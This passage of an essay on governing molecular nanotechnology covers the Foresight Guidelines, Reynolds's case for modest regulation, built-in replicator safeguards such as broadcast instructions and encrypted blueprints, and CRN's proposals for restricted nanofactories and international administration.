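The argument also depends on the assumption that a ban would leave law-abiding countries defenceless. A ban on all research would, but the Foresight Guidelines call for restrictions on misuse that leave room for defensive measures, and a treaty could make the same exception. Such a treaty would be harder to police than a total ban, because people designing defences would need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

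Anyone willing to evade a ban would also ignore voluntary guidelines. In this respect, self-regulation is better than a ban only if responsible developers, who would then have the technology too, can use it to stop irresponsible ones. Drexler had expected a period when nobody could do that. During such a period, every additional laboratory with the technology is another place from which someone could steal it. The case for guidelines over a ban therefore assumes that responsible developers could defend against irresponsible ones, which the percentages don't take into account.

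A ban can also be useful without lasting forever. If it held for twenty years before failing, people would have had that time to work on safeguards, although the ban might also have slowed research on defences that need assemblers. In their argument, the drafters treat this outcome simply as a failure.

Weapons treaties have a mixed record. Jacobstein wrote that violations of the biological weapons treaty were massive "even before the ink was dry". He also acknowledged that cooperation on nuclear weapons, whose raw materials were not widely available, had been partly effective for decades. He thought nanotechnology would be harder to control because it could use ordinary carbon. Reynolds was reassured that many nations had held biological weapons for decades without putting them to significant military use. That observation counts against his claim that a prohibition must be perfect to be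 any good, because evaders can acquire a forbidden weapon without disaster following. In 2000 Foresight wrote that a 99.99 per cent effective ban "would" lead to development by evaders, but from 2004 its text used the weaker "could".

### Reynolds's case for modest regulation

Reynolds compared three policies: prohibition, a military monopoly, and modest regulation combined with open civilian research. He thought having no special regulation at all was politically unlikely, whatever its merits.

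Some of Reynolds's objections to prohibition repeat Drexler's, but he added practical detail. The main research tools of the time were computers and two kinds of high-resolution microscope, which were inexpensive and often built by the laboratories themselves. Inspectors looking for a secret project would find no enrichment plant and no unusual chemicals. Recognisable equipment would appear as the field matured, but Reynolds thought a ban would have no credibility by then. A ban on assemblers alone would permit nearly all the research leading up to them and push only the last stage underground. A broader ban would cover chip manufacturing and much of biotechnology, and scientists in all those fields would need official approval for ordinary work. In the United States, a ban meant to keep people from acquiring knowledge might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

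Drexler had tried a private form of relinquishment himself. According to Reynolds, Drexler at first kept quiet about his ideas because he feared where they might lead. He gave this up when he realised other people could have the same ideas, and he later discovered that Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier.

Reynolds conceded that a military monopoly might work for a time, and he could see its appeal to planners who remembered what steamships and repeating rifles had done for the Western powers in the nineteenth century. He drew his warning from American nuclear secrecy, under which some information was "born classified", meaning the law restricted it from the moment anyone thought of it. One small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that its own staff could not lawfully see it without security clearance. In 1953 a scientist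 who had left the weapons programme asked the Atomic Energy Commission for a safe to hold calculations he had done in his own laboratory and was sure were secret. He had no security clearance, so producing them had been unlawful, and officials could not fix this because they considered him impossible to clear.

Reynolds expected such rules to cause more trouble in nanotechnology, where experiments were cheaper and more people had the knowledge. He also thought secret military technology would be less reliable, because fewer outsiders would find its faults, and that a monopoly might let officials hand out cures for cancer or ageing as political favours. He accepted that secrecy was less risky than prohibition in one respect, because the country would have some nanotechnology of its own if a hostile group developed the technology.

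He preferred the approach that had worked for biotechnology. The government would regulate laboratory research for safety, making sure that replicators could not escape and could not reproduce in the wild if they did. He also considered four measures for use outside the laboratory: licences for people working with the riskiest kinds of nanotechnology, export controls, professional ethics, and safety features built into the machines. He acknowledged that licences and export controls have limits. Criminals get around controls on explosives by mixing fertiliser with fuel oil, or by theft and bribery, and export controls work better for nuclear programmes, which need large plants and rare materials, than for nanotechnology.

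Reynolds emphasized professional ethics most. He called the biotechnology rules the most successful technology control of the twentieth century and attributed this largely to "soft law", professionals' expectations of each other. Colleagues can notice misconduct that officials would miss, and people who feel morally bound by a rule may follow it even when no court could enforce it. He admitted that soft law alone was not sufficient. It is weakest against deliberate abuse, which he considered the main danger, because a group that wants a weapon can recruit people who do not share the profession's values or hide its work from those who do.

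Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Reynolds also warned regulators about rules that defeat their own purpose. If a statute requires very strict rules, an agency may issue hardly any, because each one is so costly. The US workplace safety agency had controlled only ten of the many toxic substances found in workplaces. Strict standards for new products can keep older and more dangerous ones in use, as when people keep driving dirty cars because clean ones are expensive. And a company that must adopt the best available technology has less reason to invent something better. Reynolds concluded that regulators should move in small steps, although this advice assumes that early mistakes are survivable.

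He saw the Guidelines as advice for people who would later write regulations. He thought they might also protect the field from a panic in Congress. As an example, he cited a 1995 *Time* cover story about internet pornography, which was based on a study that critics later discredited. Many people credit the story with bringing about the Communications Decency Act. He hoped that if legislators suddenly became alarmed about nanotechnology, they would already have a body of careful thought to draw on.

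Biotechnology also taught him that a profession can regulate itself too quietly. Because the industry succeeded, Americans hardly discussed genetically modified food until the late 1990s, and by then its opponents could set the terms of the debate. Vicki Colvin, a nanotechnology researcher at Rice University, told Congress in 2003 that the biotechnology industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt". She contrasted it with the Human Genome Project, which had set aside 5 per cent of its annual budget to study ethical, legal and social questions.

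### More room for government by 2006

Version 3.7 of the Guidelines left open whether nanotechnology would need controls beyond voluntary ones, and said the answer might depend on how well the voluntary ones worked. The drafters wanted the "minimum necessary legal environment", but hoped the Guidelines would eventually become specific enough to form the basis of a legally enforceable framework.

By 2006 Jacobstein assumed that governments would introduce some controls, and argued that these should be well informed. He wrote that the safest course was to enact reasonable controls at the level of practitioners, industry and government, while developing ways to monitor and counter hostile use. He expected the public to want oversight by elected representatives. Health and environmental agencies would share the work, and governments would do most of the monitoring of military applications. He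 admitted that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

He argued that molecular manufacturing did not belong in a weapons treaty because it was a general means of production, closer to chemistry than to chemical weapons, though particular military uses might belong in one. Students of Reynolds had found that existing treaties might not cover weapons made with the technology, which strengthened the case for adding them. Better sensors might make verification easier, at least where inspectors had more advanced technology than those they inspected. The participants as a group still did not endorse any specific arrangement.

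Although the 2006 text was more favourable to regulation in some respects, it also made a stronger claim for soft law. Foresight had written in 2004 that soft law "may be, in some instances," as effective as hard law. Jacobstein now called it "at least as effective" in preventing unsafe practices, but offered no new evidence. Two of the other drafters, Freitas and Merkle, meanwhile wanted national and international law to prohibit any artificial replicator that was not inherently safe, and to enforce the ban with economic and judicial penalties.

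### Who adopted the rules

Zyvex became the first corporate supporter of the Guidelines in June 2000. Its endorsement meant less because Merkle and Freitas, who had helped write the Guidelines, worked there. Zyvex was also nearly the whole industry, since Khushf could find no other company with the stated goal of making assemblers. It had no replicators to restrict, so its support required little of it and did not test whether a company would obey the rules when they became expensive.

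Neither Freitas and Merkle's account of the Guidelines nor Jacobstein's history of the drafts names a laboratory that changed its practice because of them, or a funder that required the pledge Von Ehr had asked for. Jacobstein listed conferences, seminars and official hearings, and believed the project had succeeded in starting a discussion useful to policymakers and researchers. The project also aimed to get research sponsors to adopt the rules, but he wrote that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult".

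That admission points to a difficulty with asking developers to regulate a technology before it exists. Companies selling nanomaterials had no assemblers to regulate and nothing to gain from a document that associated their products with runaway machines. The few people who expected to build assemblers were mostly in Foresight's own circle and did not need to be persuaded.

The Guidelines had more influence in Washington, at least for a while. Peterson testified to the House Science Committee in April 2003, and she and Kurzweil, who was on Zyvex's board, later advised on amendments to a nanotechnology bill. According to Freitas and Merkle, the Guidelines helped shape the wording of one amendment, which called for a study of safe nanotechnology covering self-replicating machines, encryption, defensive technologies and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. Congress kept most of the study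 in section 5(c) of the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), although Freitas and Merkle thought the final law had dropped it. The Act left out the item on who should receive the capability for molecular manufacturing, which had matched one of the Guidelines' central proposals.

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, received the assignment. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), its committee set aside what it called the more futuristic aspects of nanotechnology, giving the development of AI as an example. The committee wrote that assessing the need for standards on such topics would be "premature and speculative at best". Its chapter on responsible development instead covers health and safety, including experiments in which carbon nanotubes harmed the lungs of mice and rats. The committee had met people who knew the wider debate.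 The reading list from its workshop includes two of Reynolds's papers, but not the Guidelines.

Industry did adopt voluntary measures for nanomaterials. In *Voluntary approaches by industry in the field of nanomaterials*, Fiedeler, Nentwich and colleagues (2010) surveyed examples including textile certification and a retailers' code of conduct, and already saw a trend towards compulsory registers of manufactured nanoparticles. Foresight itself took up more conventional work in July 2005, when it joined the American group advising the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. According to *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the working groups dealt with terminology, measurement, health and safety, and the specification of materials.

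## Technical controls built into replicators and nanofactories

The Foresight Guidelines also contained rules for the machines themselves. A machine that can't do something dangerous won't do it, whatever its user wants. A microwave oven has a simple control of this kind, a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door. The switch protects careless cooks, but anyone with basic tools and some time can bypass it. Most of the controls that engineers proposed for molecular nanotechnology similarly protect well against accidents but less well against a skilled person with physical access to the machine.

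Freitas and Merkle called a replicator "inherently safe" if its design prevents it from evolving or surviving mutation, and if it does not consume living things or compete with them for resources. The definition covers runaway copying but not what the machine makes, so an inherently safe replicator could still manufacture rifles.

### Broadcast instructions and artificial vitamins

Drexler's 1986 assembler carried a complete set of plans on board, as living cells do. He and Merkle later proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which a central computer stores the plans instead. The computer sends simple commands, such as an instruction to move an arm one nanometre to the left, to huge numbers of tiny constructors, which all carry them out together. The commands could travel as pressure changes in the surrounding fluid. A constructor that escaped would have no plans and receive no commands,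 so it could not copy itself.

Freitas and Merkle compared the broadcast architecture to a living cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines. They chose it for their own assembler design partly for safety, but also because constructors without plans can be smaller and simpler, and the operator can switch all of them to a new product at once. Developers are more likely to adopt a safety measure that also simplifies the machine than one that only adds cost.

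The transmitter is the weak point, since whoever controls it controls the constructors. Someone who stole constructors could also build another transmitter. Jacobstein described a version with encrypted commands, so a thief would need the key as well as the machines.

Engineers could also make copying depend on an artificial "vitamin", a substance that the machine needs, cannot make and will not find in nature. Freitas and Merkle described an assembler that can build products from carbon and hydrogen alone, but whose tool tips contain other elements. To copy itself, it needs 30 atoms each of silicon and tin (or a similar element), which it gets from molecules that the operator adds to the surrounding fluid. Without those molecules, it can still make products but cannot make another assembler.

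Requiring a vitamin for replication would stop an escaped assembler from copying itself, but it probably wouldn't stop a thief from copying a stolen one. The assembler needs only about a dozen vitamin molecules per copy. If each molecule weighed 500 times as much as a hydrogen atom, a single gram would be enough for about 10^20 copies, so nobody could limit copying by rationing the vitamin. A competent chemist might also be able to make it.

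A bulkier ingredient would be easier to police. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, later applied the idea to full-sized self-copying machines on the Moon. Their machines would need salt shipped from Earth and metals from a central depot at the lunar south pole, and cutting off either would stop the copying. They acknowledged that the salt control would not work on Mars, and that a central depot becomes a bottleneck as the machines multiply.

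### Termination dates and audit trails

The Foresight Institute's Guidelines recommend combining several built-in controls. One is to route control signals through the whole device so that no part works on its own. Another is to program devices to stop on a set date, although the Guidelines don't specify how.

A termination date limits growth only if every copy inherits the original deadline. If each copy started a fresh thirty-day clock, the population could continue indefinitely. Designers could instead limit the number of generations. Ellery and Eiben suggested a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. The limit would have to be low, because twenty generations of doubling produce about a million machines.

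Audit trails record what a system copied and when, but they do not prevent anything by themselves. They fit well with the broadcast architecture because the central computer issues every command and can keep the log.

### Preventing evolution

Even a well-contained replicator would be dangerous if its descendants could change. Evolution requires things that multiply and pass on their characteristics, sometimes inexactly. A replicator multiplies and passes on its characteristics by definition, so engineers tried to eliminate inexact copies.

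Freitas and Merkle collected several ways to keep replicators from evolving. Merkle had suggested in 1989 that artificial replicators should not reproduce sexually, since exchanging genetic information is a major source of variation in nature. Another was to store a blueprint, which describes the parts and how they fit together, rather than a recipe, which describes the steps of construction. A small change early in a recipe can alter the whole body, which gives natural selection more variation to act on. Engineered machines also tend to be brittle, so a random change is more likely to break them than to produce a working variant. Drexler concluded that building a replicator that could evolve would be a separate and challenging goal.

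Version 3.7 of the Guidelines said that replicators "must not" be able to copy themselves in an uncontrolled natural environment, but it only "discouraged" evolution within a manufacturing system. For replicators that carry their own plans, it said developers should encrypt the plans so that any copying error would "randomize" the blueprint. In a March 1991 exchange on sci.nanotech, an online discussion group, Mike Higgins had credited the idea of encrypting a replicator's "genes" to Merkle.

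Suppose the plans limit a machine to 10 copies, a number a computer might store in binary as 00001010. The leftmost digit stands for 128. If radiation turns that 0 into a 1, the number becomes 10001010, or 138. The rest of the plans are still correct, so the machine works normally, except that it makes 138 copies and gives each the same altered limit.

Now suppose the machine stores its plans in encrypted form and decrypts them before use. A suitable cipher encrypts the copy limit together with neighboring data as a single block of, say, 128 bits. Altering one bit of the encrypted block changes about half the bits of the decrypted block in no useful pattern, so the result is effectively a random choice among about 3.4 × 10^38 possible blocks. The copy limit could become any number, but the other 15 bytes in the block would be garbled too, and the machine would almost certainly fail.

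This works only if nearly all of those blocks are nonsense. If a block contained only measurements, and the machine accepted any number as a measurement, it might still build something from the scrambled version. Designers would need to add a check that the decrypted plans were valid.

Block ciphers, such as the Advanced Encryption Standard that the US government adopted in 2001, can scramble a block in this way, but stream ciphers cannot because they combine the message with a secret sequence one bit at a time. Altering one encrypted bit then changes only the matching bit of the plans, and the copy limit goes from 10 to 138 as it did without encryption. A block cipher in "counter mode" has the same fault because it works like a stream cipher.

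Even with a good block cipher, one wrong bit may scramble only a small part of the blueprint. In cipher block chaining, a common method, the error ruins its own block and changes a single bit in the next, but the remaining blocks decrypt correctly. To ruin the whole blueprint, engineers would need a wide-block cipher, which treats the entire file as one block. One weaker option is a simple scheme in the online discussion *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, which makes the meaning of each byte depend on a checksum of the bytes before it. One error would make everything after it unreadable, but the earlier instructions would survive.

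A checksum, a short number calculated from the plans, can also work as an activation key. The machine recalculates it before copying and halts or destroys itself if the result is wrong. Error-correcting codes instead repair damage to the plans, so fewer faulty copies arise. A machine could use both, repairing the errors it can and shutting down if any remain.

### Faults outside the blueprint

None of these methods protects against a fault that passes from one machine to the next without changing the plans. Phoenix raised this problem in another March 1991 message to sci.nanotech. He had hoped to prove that mutation was impossible in a machine that checks the programs in each new copy before switching it on. Then he thought of a robot arm that has lost a little precision and builds other arms with the same defect. The machine's computer might never detect the defect, because it can inspect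 the outside world only through its own hardware. Yudkowsky, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, called Foresight's encryption rule sensible and argued that these hardware faults would rarely matter. He imagined a replicator that normally copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a lucky fault that reduces this to 999.99999 seconds. The faulty line would need 100 million doublings to double its numbers relative to the normal one. A replicator the size of a bacterium would need only about 130 doublings to reach the mass of the Earth, so the replicators would run out of material long before the fault became common.

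A commenter on the same page replied that a single change might be enough to cause a disaster. If a replicator has a circuit that stops it copying, and a mutation in its code produces offspring without a working circuit, those offspring could multiply out of control without evolving anything complicated. Encryption works well against that kind of mutation, because the mutation would garble the code. It does not help if the circuit fails through a hardware fault that the machine also passes on, which would be rare but might need to happen only once.

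Encryption also protects much better against accidental changes than against deliberate attack. A replicator that reads its own encrypted plans must contain the key, and someone who captured and dissected one might extract it. In the Guidelines, encryption was also meant to discourage piracy and the spread of the technology. Dyson found the use of encryption against hijacking the most interesting idea in the Guidelines, and wondered whether cells had evolved something similar against viruses. Unlike a virus, though, a human attacker would study the target. Yudkowsky approved of the encryption rule, but this did not commit him to a similar rule for AI, because he had already ruled out plans for AI that depended on the machine staying limited.

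### Manufacturing without free-living replicators

The simplest way to control free-living replicators is not to build any. In June 2004, Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* announced a paper by Phoenix and Drexler called "Safe exponential manufacturing". In exponential manufacturing, equipment can make more equipment, so capacity keeps doubling. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory could do this even if none of its machines could copy itself.

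According to CRN, as quoted by Freitas and Merkle, a free-living replicator would have to combine five abilities in one tiny package to become grey goo: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying and interpreting its own blueprints, breaking down whatever chemicals it found, and building new machinery from them. The small machines in a nanofactory need only the last of these, because the factory holds them in place and supplies their power, purified chemicals and instructions. Jacobstein compared a machine taken out of such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

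In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) had already described how the parts might fit together. A single fabricator placing a million atoms a second would take more than a billion years to build one gram of product, so the design uses enormous numbers of fabricators. Each makes a block about 200 nanometres wide. Machinery then joins eight blocks into one twice as wide, joins eight of those into a larger one, and so on. After about 18 rounds the blocks are 5 centimetres wide, and a factory about a metre across delivers eight of them every few hours. The products can unfold afterwards, so they can be larger than the factory.

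Phoenix and Drexler recognised that someone might build a dangerous replicator anyway, and wrote that society "can and should" prohibit it. In 2000, Freitas had called for an immediate international moratorium on self-copying machines that forage for their own materials, exempting computer simulations. Such a ban would be narrower than Joy's relinquishment, and manufacturers would have less reason to resist it because they would not need the banned machines.

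People could still misuse a safe factory. In *Nanofactory Design Study Prompts Concern*, Treder wrote, "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might."

### CRN's restricted nanofactory

*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003), published by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in January 2003, proposed a fairly large, self-contained nanofactory under central control. Phoenix and Treder thought it would "pose no inherent danger" and could be widely used. The Foresight Guidelines would have restricted the means of molecular manufacturing to responsible developers, while CRN would have let ordinary people have a factory but not control how it worked.

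The plan separates control of the factories from control of their products. Every factory would have the same strict protection against tampering and unauthorised use, because a factory can make more factories. Rules for products could vary with the danger, so a chair might need little review while a weapon might be available to almost nobody.

Suppose an engineer designs a folding wheelchair for people to make at home, using a catalogue of ready-made blocks, each less than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. A block of the size Phoenix used could hold a simple processor or a set of tiny motors. She can choose and place the blocks, but she cannot rearrange the atoms inside them, so she cannot design a new fabricator. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on what the blocks do together.

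She submits the finished file to the authority in charge of a central library, which CRN wanted an international body to run. If the reviewers approve the design, the authority adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the file with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters even one bit of the design, the signature no longer matches.

When a customer orders the wheelchair, his factory requests permission from the authority for that job. The authority can check that the factory is genuine and that the customer is allowed to make this product. The factory then verifies the signature and builds the chair. If the authority learns that someone has stolen the factory or tampered with it, it can refuse further jobs or disable the factory remotely.

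The building blocks offer less protection against weapons than against new molecular machinery. Motors, processors and very strong materials are enough for a small armed drone, so reviewers would have to recognise a dangerous design made from harmless parts. They would also have to notice when several harmless products can be assembled into one they would have rejected. Researchers who needed to design at the molecular level would need another kind of access, perhaps like Drexler's sealed laboratories.

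### Could the controls be "virtually unbreakable"?

Phoenix and Treder thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable". This is plausible for the encryption itself, even against the computers that molecular manufacturing might produce. If each trial took one operation, Drexler's one-kilogram computer, at 10^21 operations a second, could try every 80-bit key in about 20 minutes but would need around 10 billion years to try every 128-bit key. A billion such computers would reduce that to about ten years, but a 256-bit key would make the search infeasible again.

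An attacker would have better options than guessing keys. An employee of the authority could sign a forbidden design, a reviewer could approve one by mistake, or a thief could steal the signing key. Owners would have unlimited time alone with their factories and could try to replace the component that checks signatures. A sensor that destroys the factory when someone opens it would make this harder, but the designers would have to anticipate every way in, including those that use instruments made by other nanofactories.

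Each factory must be much more secure if there are many of them. Suppose there are a million, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being broken into in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach is then about 63 per cent. To keep it down to 1 per cent, the chance for each factory would have to be about one in 100 million. The breaches would not really be independent, since a method that worked on one factory would probably work on every other factory of the same design. CRN knew this pattern from computer viruses, which a few skilled people write and many less skilled people, whom programmers call "script kiddies", release. It worried that script kiddies might also release modified versions of grey goo.

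### How fast one unrestricted factory could multiply

A breach would be so serious because an unrestricted factory could make more unrestricted factories. If each factory took one hour to copy itself and every copy started copying at once, the number would double every hour. One factory would become 1,024 in ten hours and about 16.8 million in a day. If only the original made copies, there would be 25 factories after a day. Treder said that each tabletop factory could make ten thousand more "pretty quickly", which would take about 14 hours at the doubling rate.

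Slower copying changes the result less than one might expect. Drexler calculated that production equipment could double in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). The Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, reasoned that a nanofactory would have to make its own weight in about 12 hours or less, because otherwise nobody could have developed it.

| Copying time | About 1,000 factories | About 1 million | About 1 billion |
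|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| 10,000 seconds | 28 hours | 2.3 days | 3.5 days |
| 12 hours | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days |

These times assume unlimited power and raw material, which nobody would have. If a factory weighed 10 kilograms, the 16.8 million factories made in a day would weigh 168,000 tonnes, and an illicit owner could hardly obtain that much feedstock unnoticed. A thousand factories would need only about 10 tonnes. Freitas and Merkle proposed simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane for their assembler, and these are ordinary industrial chemicals. Limited supplies would therefore stop the growth well short of the calculated numbers, but perhaps not before the owner had enough factories to equip a small army.

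Phoenix and Treder warned that a single breach could defeat the whole scheme. The authority could not disable the new factories remotely, because their owner would have built them without the part that responds to the authority's commands. It would have to find them, and the owner could distribute a thousand within a day of the breach.

Someone could also get an unrestricted factory without breaking any of CRN's controls. Phoenix had concluded that engineers could already design nearly everything in a nanofactory except the fabricator. A government that developed its own fabricator might therefore build a factory quite soon afterwards, and it would have no reason to include CRN's locks.

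## International administration of molecular manufacturing

CRN's restricted nanofactory needs an authority that approves every design and can disable a stolen machine anywhere in the world. Phoenix and Treder thought no existing organisation could do this, so they called for a new one. CRN wanted international agreements in force before anyone had a working nanofactory, whereas the Monterey participants had declined to endorse any treaty on nanotechnology.

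### Why CRN wanted a new institution

CRN worried most about war. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) argued that two things had prevented a third world war: trade and mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power could still destroy a country that attacked it. He expected molecular manufacturing to weaken both.

Deterrence works best when each side has a fair idea of what the other can do. Outsiders can track a nuclear weapons programme, but a country with nanofactories could test cheap prototypes and then build vast numbers of a new weapon overnight. Its neighbours would not know how strong it might be a week later, and might decide to attack first. Treder also expected the technology to reach more countries than had nuclear weapons, as well as rival factions within countries.

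Treder's point about trade is less convincing. A country that can make everything it needs from local materials has less reason to stay on good terms with its suppliers. But trade may have offered less protection against war than he supposed, since the European powers traded heavily with each other in 1914 and went to war anyway.

If only one country had the technology, there would be no arms race, but that country could dominate everyone else. In *Revolution in a Box*, CRN's founders told the futurist Jamais Cascio (2006) that even a medium-sized nation would become a superpower if it alone had molecular manufacturing, and probably the only superpower if it were ruthless enough.

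A country that tried to keep the technology to itself would also create a black market. Treder told a workshop in July 2005, in a talk published in *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2006), by Hughes, Mulhall and colleagues, that a nanofactory might be as small as a penny, so a traveller could carry one across a border in a pocket and use it to build larger ones. Phoenix expected many customers. He wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) that people who were refused cheap, lifesaving products would have a strong incentive to steal the technology or break its locks. He feared that rich countries would refuse them, because the United States had recently blocked an attempt at the World Trade Organization to supply affordable medicines to poor countries.

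Loose control of molecular manufacturing makes it easier to build weapons, but tight control makes smuggling more profitable. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) therefore objected to leaving each problem to a separate body. In CRN's *Patchwork regulation of nanotech could be grave danger, warns CRN* (2003), Phoenix called a patchwork of extreme solutions "a grave danger". For example, an arms-control agency that banned private nanofactories might create a black market that later armed a terrorist group. Phoenix noted that a fairly small international effort had kept some control over nuclear technology, but he attributed this to the technology's few uses, such as bombs, power and cancer treatment.

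CRN also wanted to start early because the technology might develop quickly. Phoenix thought that a working nanofactory might follow the first assembler in well under a year. In 2003 he estimated that a successful programme might cost billions of dollars and take several years, but that a decade later it might cost only $100 million. Many companies and countries could afford that, and he thought control would then be almost impossible. He expected the technology within thirty years and possibly within ten.

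### The call of October 2003

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) announced its proposal on 21 October 2003, after Treder had presented it at an academic conference in Darmstadt, Germany. In *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), he said the world did not need the new system yet but might take as long as twenty years to create it, and the technology could arrive sooner.

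Those twenty years ended in October 2023, and neither the administration nor a nanofactory existed. CRN was wrong about how urgent the need was. But its argument about the order of events doesn't depend on the date. If institutions take decades to build and the last stage of the technology takes months, a government that waits for a working assembler will start building them too late.

CRN told Cascio that "responsible" development had five parts:

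- taking effective precautions against a new arms race
- preventing one nation, bloc of nations or multinational corporation from monopolising the technology
- sharing its benefits as widely as possible, to avoid a "nano-divide"
- adopting sensible global regulations on its environmental effects, good and bad
- guarding against severe economic disruption and the social chaos and suffering that might follow

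Preventing both an arms race and a monopoly is hard, because the surest way to prevent an arms race is to put all the factories under one authority, which is itself a monopoly. CRN's definition rules out control by a nation, a bloc or a company, but allows control by a body that represents everyone. Much therefore depends on whether such a body would act for everyone, and Phoenix had tried to work out what kind of organisation could be trusted to control the factories.

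### Three systems of ethics

Phoenix had written two papers on this question in late 2002. In *Three Systems Of Ethics For Diverse Applications*, Phoenix (2002) used "ethics" to mean the rules an organisation expects its members to follow, which may differ from their private morals. A poker player, for example, may bluff without being a dishonest person. Phoenix took two systems of rules from Jane Jacobs's *Systems of Survival* and added a third.

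Guardian ethics suit armies, police forces and regulators, which protect things that one side can gain only if another loses them, as when a thief steals a car. Commercial ethics suit trade, where both sides can gain, as when a farmer with spare wheat swaps with a farmer who has spare eggs. Phoenix's third system, information ethics, suits things that people can copy at almost no cost. The programmers who wrote the free operating system Linux lost nothing when another user copied it, and they gained a wider reputation.

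| | Guardian | Commercial | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safety | Profit | Freedom |
| Use of force | Common | Frowned on | Unthinkable |
| Openness | Secretive | Partly open | Very open |
| Planning horizon | Decades | Years | Months |
| Some of its rules | Be loyal, keep to tradition, shun trading | Be honest, compete, respect contracts | Publish everything, respect authorship, ignore ownership |

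Mixing the rules produces what Jacobs called "monstrous moral hybrids". In her example, a police department tried to become more efficient by paying officers a bonus for each arrest, and the officers made many false arrests to collect it. Efficiency is a virtue in a shop, where a customer who dislikes the goods can leave, but a person under arrest cannot leave.

Nanotechnology needs all three systems, because a nanofactory can make weapons, goods for sale and free copies of anything. *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (Phoenix, 2002) argued that no organisation could follow all three sets of rules at once, and that even separate branches under one leadership would be difficult to run. Phoenix wanted several organisations, with clear lines of responsibility, to share a single network of nanofactories. His model was the internet, which government agencies, companies and hobbyists had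 all helped to build and used. Guardians would regulate the factories, companies would charge tolls, and volunteers would improve the system and give designs away.

### One water filter under three sets of rules

Phoenix listed water filters among the basic products that billions of people lacked and nanofactories could easily make. Suppose an engineer designs one with pores that let water through and stop bacteria. She follows information ethics, so she publishes the design and asks only for credit. Someone in another country improves it for muddy rivers and publishes the new version. Neither charges a royalty. Treder estimated that raw materials would cost about a dollar a pound, so a household with access to a nanofactory could make a one-pound filter for about a dollar.

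A regulator has to approve the filter before any factory will build it. The regulator checks that the filter does not shed tiny particles into the water and that nobody can easily turn it into something dangerous. Reversing the flow, for example, might collect bacteria instead of removing them. This is guardian work, so the regulator should not sell filters or earn more money for approving more designs. Being paid per approval would create the same kind of incentive as the police officers' arrest bonuses.

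A company then takes the free design and adds a fitting for kitchen taps, clear instructions and a replacement service. Phoenix expected customers to pay for such convenience because volunteers tend to make products that work well but are awkward to use. The company's sales and tolls would help pay for the network, which neither the regulator nor the volunteers could fund alone.

Each group would do harm if it controlled the filter alone. Under commercial ethics, companies have no obligation to people who cannot pay, so the poorest families would go without. Guardians tend to resist change and might keep a useful filter under review for years. The volunteers might publish an unsafe design, or a filter that could also be used as laboratory equipment for making a weapon.

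The groups would still clash. Phoenix thought the biggest problem might be getting volunteer designers to accept regulation, since one of their rules is to "shun authority". An impatient designer might build an illegal factory. He hoped designers would also learn responsibility during their long training, and he pointed out that medical researchers already submit their experiments to review boards.

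It is less clear who would settle a dispute between the groups. If the regulator rejects the filter and its designer appeals, someone must decide whether the regulator has overstepped. Phoenix observed that governments normally keep other organisations within their limits, but are themselves guardians and do not understand their own limits well. A world administration would have the same difficulty, with no higher government to correct it.

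### Treder's plan for a treaty organisation

Treder said in his July 2005 workshop talk that the safest course "in an ideal world" was a single international programme in which all countries developed molecular manufacturing together. With only one programme, there would be no race and the same rules would apply to everyone. Phoenix had suggested such a programme in 2003, and had warned that countries with their own established programmes would be less willing to join. Leaders would have to accept "giving up some control in order to retain some control".

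In *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production*, Treder (2006) also wrote that a treaty organisation would probably have to administer environmental policies covering all countries, since pollution crosses borders. He thought product safety and the security of the factories might require further agreements, and that all of these arrangements had to be in place before the technology existed.

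He did not want CRN to write the policies alone. The Foresight Institute and Battelle, a large non-profit research company, had begun a technical roadmap for molecular manufacturing, and CRN expected the roadmap to speed up development. CRN responded by organising a policy task force. It planned to use the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and revise their answers after seeing those of the others. Jerome Glenn, who ran a futures research project associated with the United Nations University, agreed to help.

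The experts, not CRN, would define the problems. Treder wanted separate groups to work on economic, military, environmental and social policy, then compare their proposals to see where one would undermine another. CRN would publish the combined recommendations and promote them to organisations that could carry them out.

This was a sensible way to avoid a patchwork, but it postponed the hardest decisions. Treder did not specify how countries would vote in the treaty organisation, who would pay for it, or what it could do to a country that refused an inspection. A Delphi panel can show where experts agree, but governments could still refuse to give up their weapons.

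CRN's founders took a milder position in 2008 than CRN had in 2003, when it treated a worldwide administration as something that would have to be built. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on threats to humanity, Phoenix and Treder (2008) argued that most nanoscale technologies posed no significant global catastrophic risk but that molecular manufacturing might pose several, with high probability. The main ones were advanced weapons, self-perpetuating replicators, radical human enhancement and engineering projects large enough to damage the planet. They concluded that responsible development was still justified, partly because the technology could relieve poverty and reduce some other risks, and they called for more study of the dangers. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, a conference abstract on the same subject, Treder and Phoenix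 wrote that some form of international regulation "may be required".

### Rothblatt's IntelRep

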